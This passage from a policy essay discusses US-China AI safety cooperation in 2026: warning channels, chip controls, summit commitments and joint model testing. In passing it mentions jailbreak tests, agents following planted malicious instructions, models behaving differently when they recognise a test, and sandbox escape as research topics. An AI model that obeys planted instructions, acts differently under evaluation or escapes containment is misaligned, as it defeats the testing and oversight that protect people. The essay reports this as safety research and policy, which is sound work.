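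A low threshold also has a drawback, since officials who receive hundreds of trivial alerts will stop reading them carefully. The governments could begin with a short list of incidents that always require a message, such as an AI system entering the other country's hospital, power grid or military networks. They could also agree that a first message is not an admission of fault, so that officials don't delay it to consult lawyers.

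*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes a standing body that would work on such questions before a crisis. They model it on the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss encounters between their ships and aircraft. They argue that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both countries benefit.

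The maritime talks also show how such a channel can fail. China cancelled them in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They resumed only in 2024. In February 2023 the Chinese defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. A government that refuses calls to show displeasure may also refuse one when it is most needed. In September 2026 the two governments also agreed to speed up their work on military crisis communications (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). Practice with those communications may help the AI channel as much as any agreement about AI.

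### New chip restrictions four days before Shenzhen

On 15 November 2026, four days before the presidents met again, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on AI chips. Export rules already restricted shipments of the most advanced American chips to China, but Chinese companies could still use such chips remotely by renting time in other countries' data centres. The new rule aims to close this route. It restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under US arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

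The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), released it at their direction. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a specialist who had never seen the bureau issue a rule it had not written. Treasury Secretary Bessent also leads the American side of the trade talks in which officials discuss AI. He was preparing to discuss the safety of China's AI work in the same week that his department was restricting China's access to computing power.

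In Geneva, Chinese negotiators had complained about American restrictions, and the Chinese delegates in Suzhou thought fruitful cooperation on AI would need an agreement on chips. Even so, Xi did not cancel the Shenzhen meeting or withdraw the offer to talk about AI. Beijing may have wanted the trade truce more than it minded the rule. China was also trying to rely less on American chips. Bessent said afterwards that Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips they could still buy under licence.

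### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

Trump is the only source for "minimum guardrails." After the meeting on 19 November, he told NBC that the two leaders thought it good to have at least that much, but that "we didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulations meant to control and suppress the technology. "Minimum" seems to describe how much Trump was willing to accept, and it does not specify what a developer should do.

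Bessent reported something more definite the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". But he also said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and that no major operation should be launched without a human. Many warships carry guns that can detect an incoming missile and fire at it automatically, because a sailor would be too slow. Bessent's first wording would forbid this, while the other two would probably allow it.

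The Chinese readout contains neither the guardrails nor the military promise. In the version in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi said the countries should coordinate against the security risks of AI and ensure that it always stays under human control. Trump named "super intelligence" as a field for more cooperation, along with farm products and energy. Xi's phrase is broad enough to include military decisions, so the accounts do not contradict each other. Still, the evidence for this agreement is much weaker than for the one in Lima, where both governments published the same sentence.

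It is also doubtful that the promised November round of the dialogue took place. In October, a reporter asked a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson when it would be held and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson suggested asking the department in charge, according to the financial news site Wallstreetcn. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said it would advance the dialogue, and the presidents did talk about AI there. But by early December neither government was known to have announced a separate session, a list of delegates or an agenda. China announced that the Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video on 13 November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Its silence about an AI session therefore probably means there was none. Officials may count the presidents' conversation as the November exchange. Trump and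 Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What exchanging test methods would involve

Besides the warning channel, Bessent expected the governments to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest either government has come to proposing technical work. Bucknall and colleagues put evaluations among the harder areas for rivals to work on together, but a group of friendlier governments has tried a version of this work three times.

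The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led its first joint test, on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download. They tested its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts when the right answer was in a text it had been given. They wanted to compare the testers more than to grade the model, and they found that small differences in method could change the results considerably.

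The number of attempts is one such difference. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain question 5 percent of the time, a tester who asks once has a 5 percent chance of seeing it. A tester who asks 20 times has a chance of

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64, or 64 percent.

The first could honestly report that the model had refused, and the second could honestly report that the model's safeguards had failed. If two rival governments got such different results, they might accuse each other of lying unless they had already compared procedures.

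In the second exercise, in early 2025, Singapore's institute led others in testing whether safeguards work equally well in different languages. They used Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, and Google's Gemma 2, both of which can be downloaded. They translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, and "jailbreaks", which are tricks that get a model to ignore its rules. Another AI model marked the answers, and people then checked the marking.

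How well the safeguards worked depended on the language and the kind of harm. The automatic marker was more reliable in some cases than in others, and the testers concluded that they needed translations that fit local culture and clearer instructions for the human markers. For example, a literal translation of an English request for help with fraud may name a bank or a form of identification that does not exist in Kenya, so it would be a poor test of whether the model would help a Kenyan fraudster.

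The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cybersecurity. The testers again concentrated on method, because nobody yet knew how to test agents well. An agent can fail a task because it is unsafe, because it is incompetent, or because the test environment is broken, and the final score may be the same in each case.

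China has never belonged to the network. Its closest equivalent to an AI safety institute, the China AI Safety and Development Association, combines several existing bodies, including Tsinghua and CAICT, and presented itself in Paris in February 2025. The American institute has also become less involved in the joint work, and the reports on the second and third exercises do not list it among the participants. A test with China would therefore probably start outside the network, though the two governments could borrow the network's design.

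The two governments might choose one downloadable model from each country, so that neither developer had to give outsiders access to its computers. Officials would agree on the prompts, the languages, the number of attempts and the marking rules. Each country's testers would then run all the tests in their own country and exchange the models' answers and marks. A first round could cover privacy and fraud and leave out weapons.

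The comparison needs some care. If both teams mark the same 500 answers as safe or unsafe and agree on 440 of them, they agree 88 percent of the time. But if each team calls 90 percent of answers safe, they would agree 82 percent of the time by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Statisticians correct for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33.

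The teams' level of agreement is only a third of the way from chance to full agreement. The 60 disputed answers would then be the most useful result. If most of them concern political speech, the teams disagree about what counts as harm, and better instructions will not help. If most concern fraud, one team has probably misunderstood the marking rules, which is easy to correct.

Working together would also make the results harder to dismiss. In September 2025 the American institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published its own tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. That could be a valuable warning to DeepSeek's engineers, but Chinese officials had an easy reason to ignore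 it because it came from a rival government that also used the results to argue for buying American.

### What the experts advised

Most of the American specialists who wrote or spoke about the dialogue in 2026 advised the governments to start small. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want a modest exchange of technical practices without negotiation. Officials would compare how they deal with cyber threats, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems, leaving out export controls, policy on open-source models, and Chinese access to American models. Based on the Geneva experience, MacCarthy and Schonander also think each delegation should pair senior officials with technical experts.

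The exchange would need no treaty, and either country could adopt a good idea without the other's consent. But without a treaty, neither could oblige the other to do anything.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution applied similar reasoning to incidents when he recommended "selective sharing" at a Brookings event in October, described in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). The governments would start by sharing limited information about incidents that worry them, including cases already in the news, and add to it later, rather than first negotiating what each must disclose. A first meeting could go through one published case and compare what each government would have wanted to know, and when. This would expose almost nothing, and it might reveal a mismatch between thresholds before a crisis did.

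At the same event, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment described the best likely outcome as "short of cooperation" but better than unrestrained competition. Each country would work on the safety of its own models in parallel, and engineers would exchange techniques without promising equal restraint. Sheehan suggested research on loss of control, on models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and on building a sandbox (an isolated test environment) that models cannot escape, all problems that testers in both countries face. But the best method for escaping a sandbox would also help an attacker, so the engineers would have to be selective about which techniques they shared, as well as which incidents.

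James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, does not think arms control is a suitable model yet. The two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need. He considers standards, principles and guidelines more realistic. The long American–Soviet dispute over measuring nuclear explosions gives some support to his view. But the joint measurements of 1988 helped settle that dispute, and jointly testing AI models could supply some of the missing data.

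Chinese specialists tend to want a somewhat wider agenda, though they also start with risks. The Tsinghua centre CISS suggests organising the dialogue around three classes of risk from the *International AI Safety Report*: misuse by people outside government, malfunctions of advanced systems, and systemic risks. The first two match MacCarthy and Schonander's list quite well. Systemic risks, which in that report include job losses and the concentration of AI in a few countries, would be a harder topic because China could argue that American chip controls contribute to that concentration. The Fudan centre also expected the talks to cover export controls, which MacCarthy and Schonander would exclude.

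The evidence so far favours discussing chip rules and AI safety separately, since the November chip rule did not end the safety talks. This evidence is weak because the talks required so little of either government. Chinese engineers who had just lost access to rented chips might be less willing to show Americans how they test their models.

### Why the governments started with danger

In 2024, the governments' agenda may have differed from the Track II lists because different people wrote them. Security officials led the American side in Geneva and naturally talked about security, while business people and academics wrote the Suzhou agreement. This explanation fits 2026 less well, because trade officials took over and the subject hardly changed. Bessent, for example, is responsible for the economy, but he talked about military decisions when he returned from Shenzhen.

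Domestic politics probably had some effect. The September agreement followed weeks of calls by prominent people in technology and politics for stricter regulation of AI, according to ChinaTechNews. A warning channel addressed those calls, which a joint model for reading chest scans would not have done. But the governments also chose risk as their subject in May 2024, when there was much less public pressure.

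Another possibility is that the presidents were already handling the safer fields through other channels. The renewed science agreement covers climate and influenza data, and the Board of Trade deals with farm goods. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, contrasted AI with agricultural trade, which Chen advised the governments to pick as "something relatively easy to start" (Ng). If so, the presidents did start with less sensitive fields in their relationship as a whole, and AI was one of the hard subjects. This explanation fits the American side well but the Chinese side less well, since Xi had listed AI beside infectious disease.

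The form of the cooperation best explains what the two governments chose first. Each government can carry out all the AI commitments from Geneva to Shenzhen on its own. It can keep a human in its own chain of command and decide for itself when to send a warning. These commitments require coordination, whereas the health projects on the Track II lists require collaboration, which both countries' data laws had made difficult by 2025.

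Fear of an accident must still be part of the explanation, because the governments could have coordinated on something harmless, such as a glossary of medical AI terms, but chose subjects in which one country's mistake could hurt the other. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) gives a similar account of the Brookings–Tsinghua talks. It says that mutual interest rather than trust sustained them, since both governments saw that AI could cause an escalation neither intended.

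Exchanging test methods would be the first item on the official agenda to go beyond coordination, because the governments cannot compare tests without showing each other how they test.
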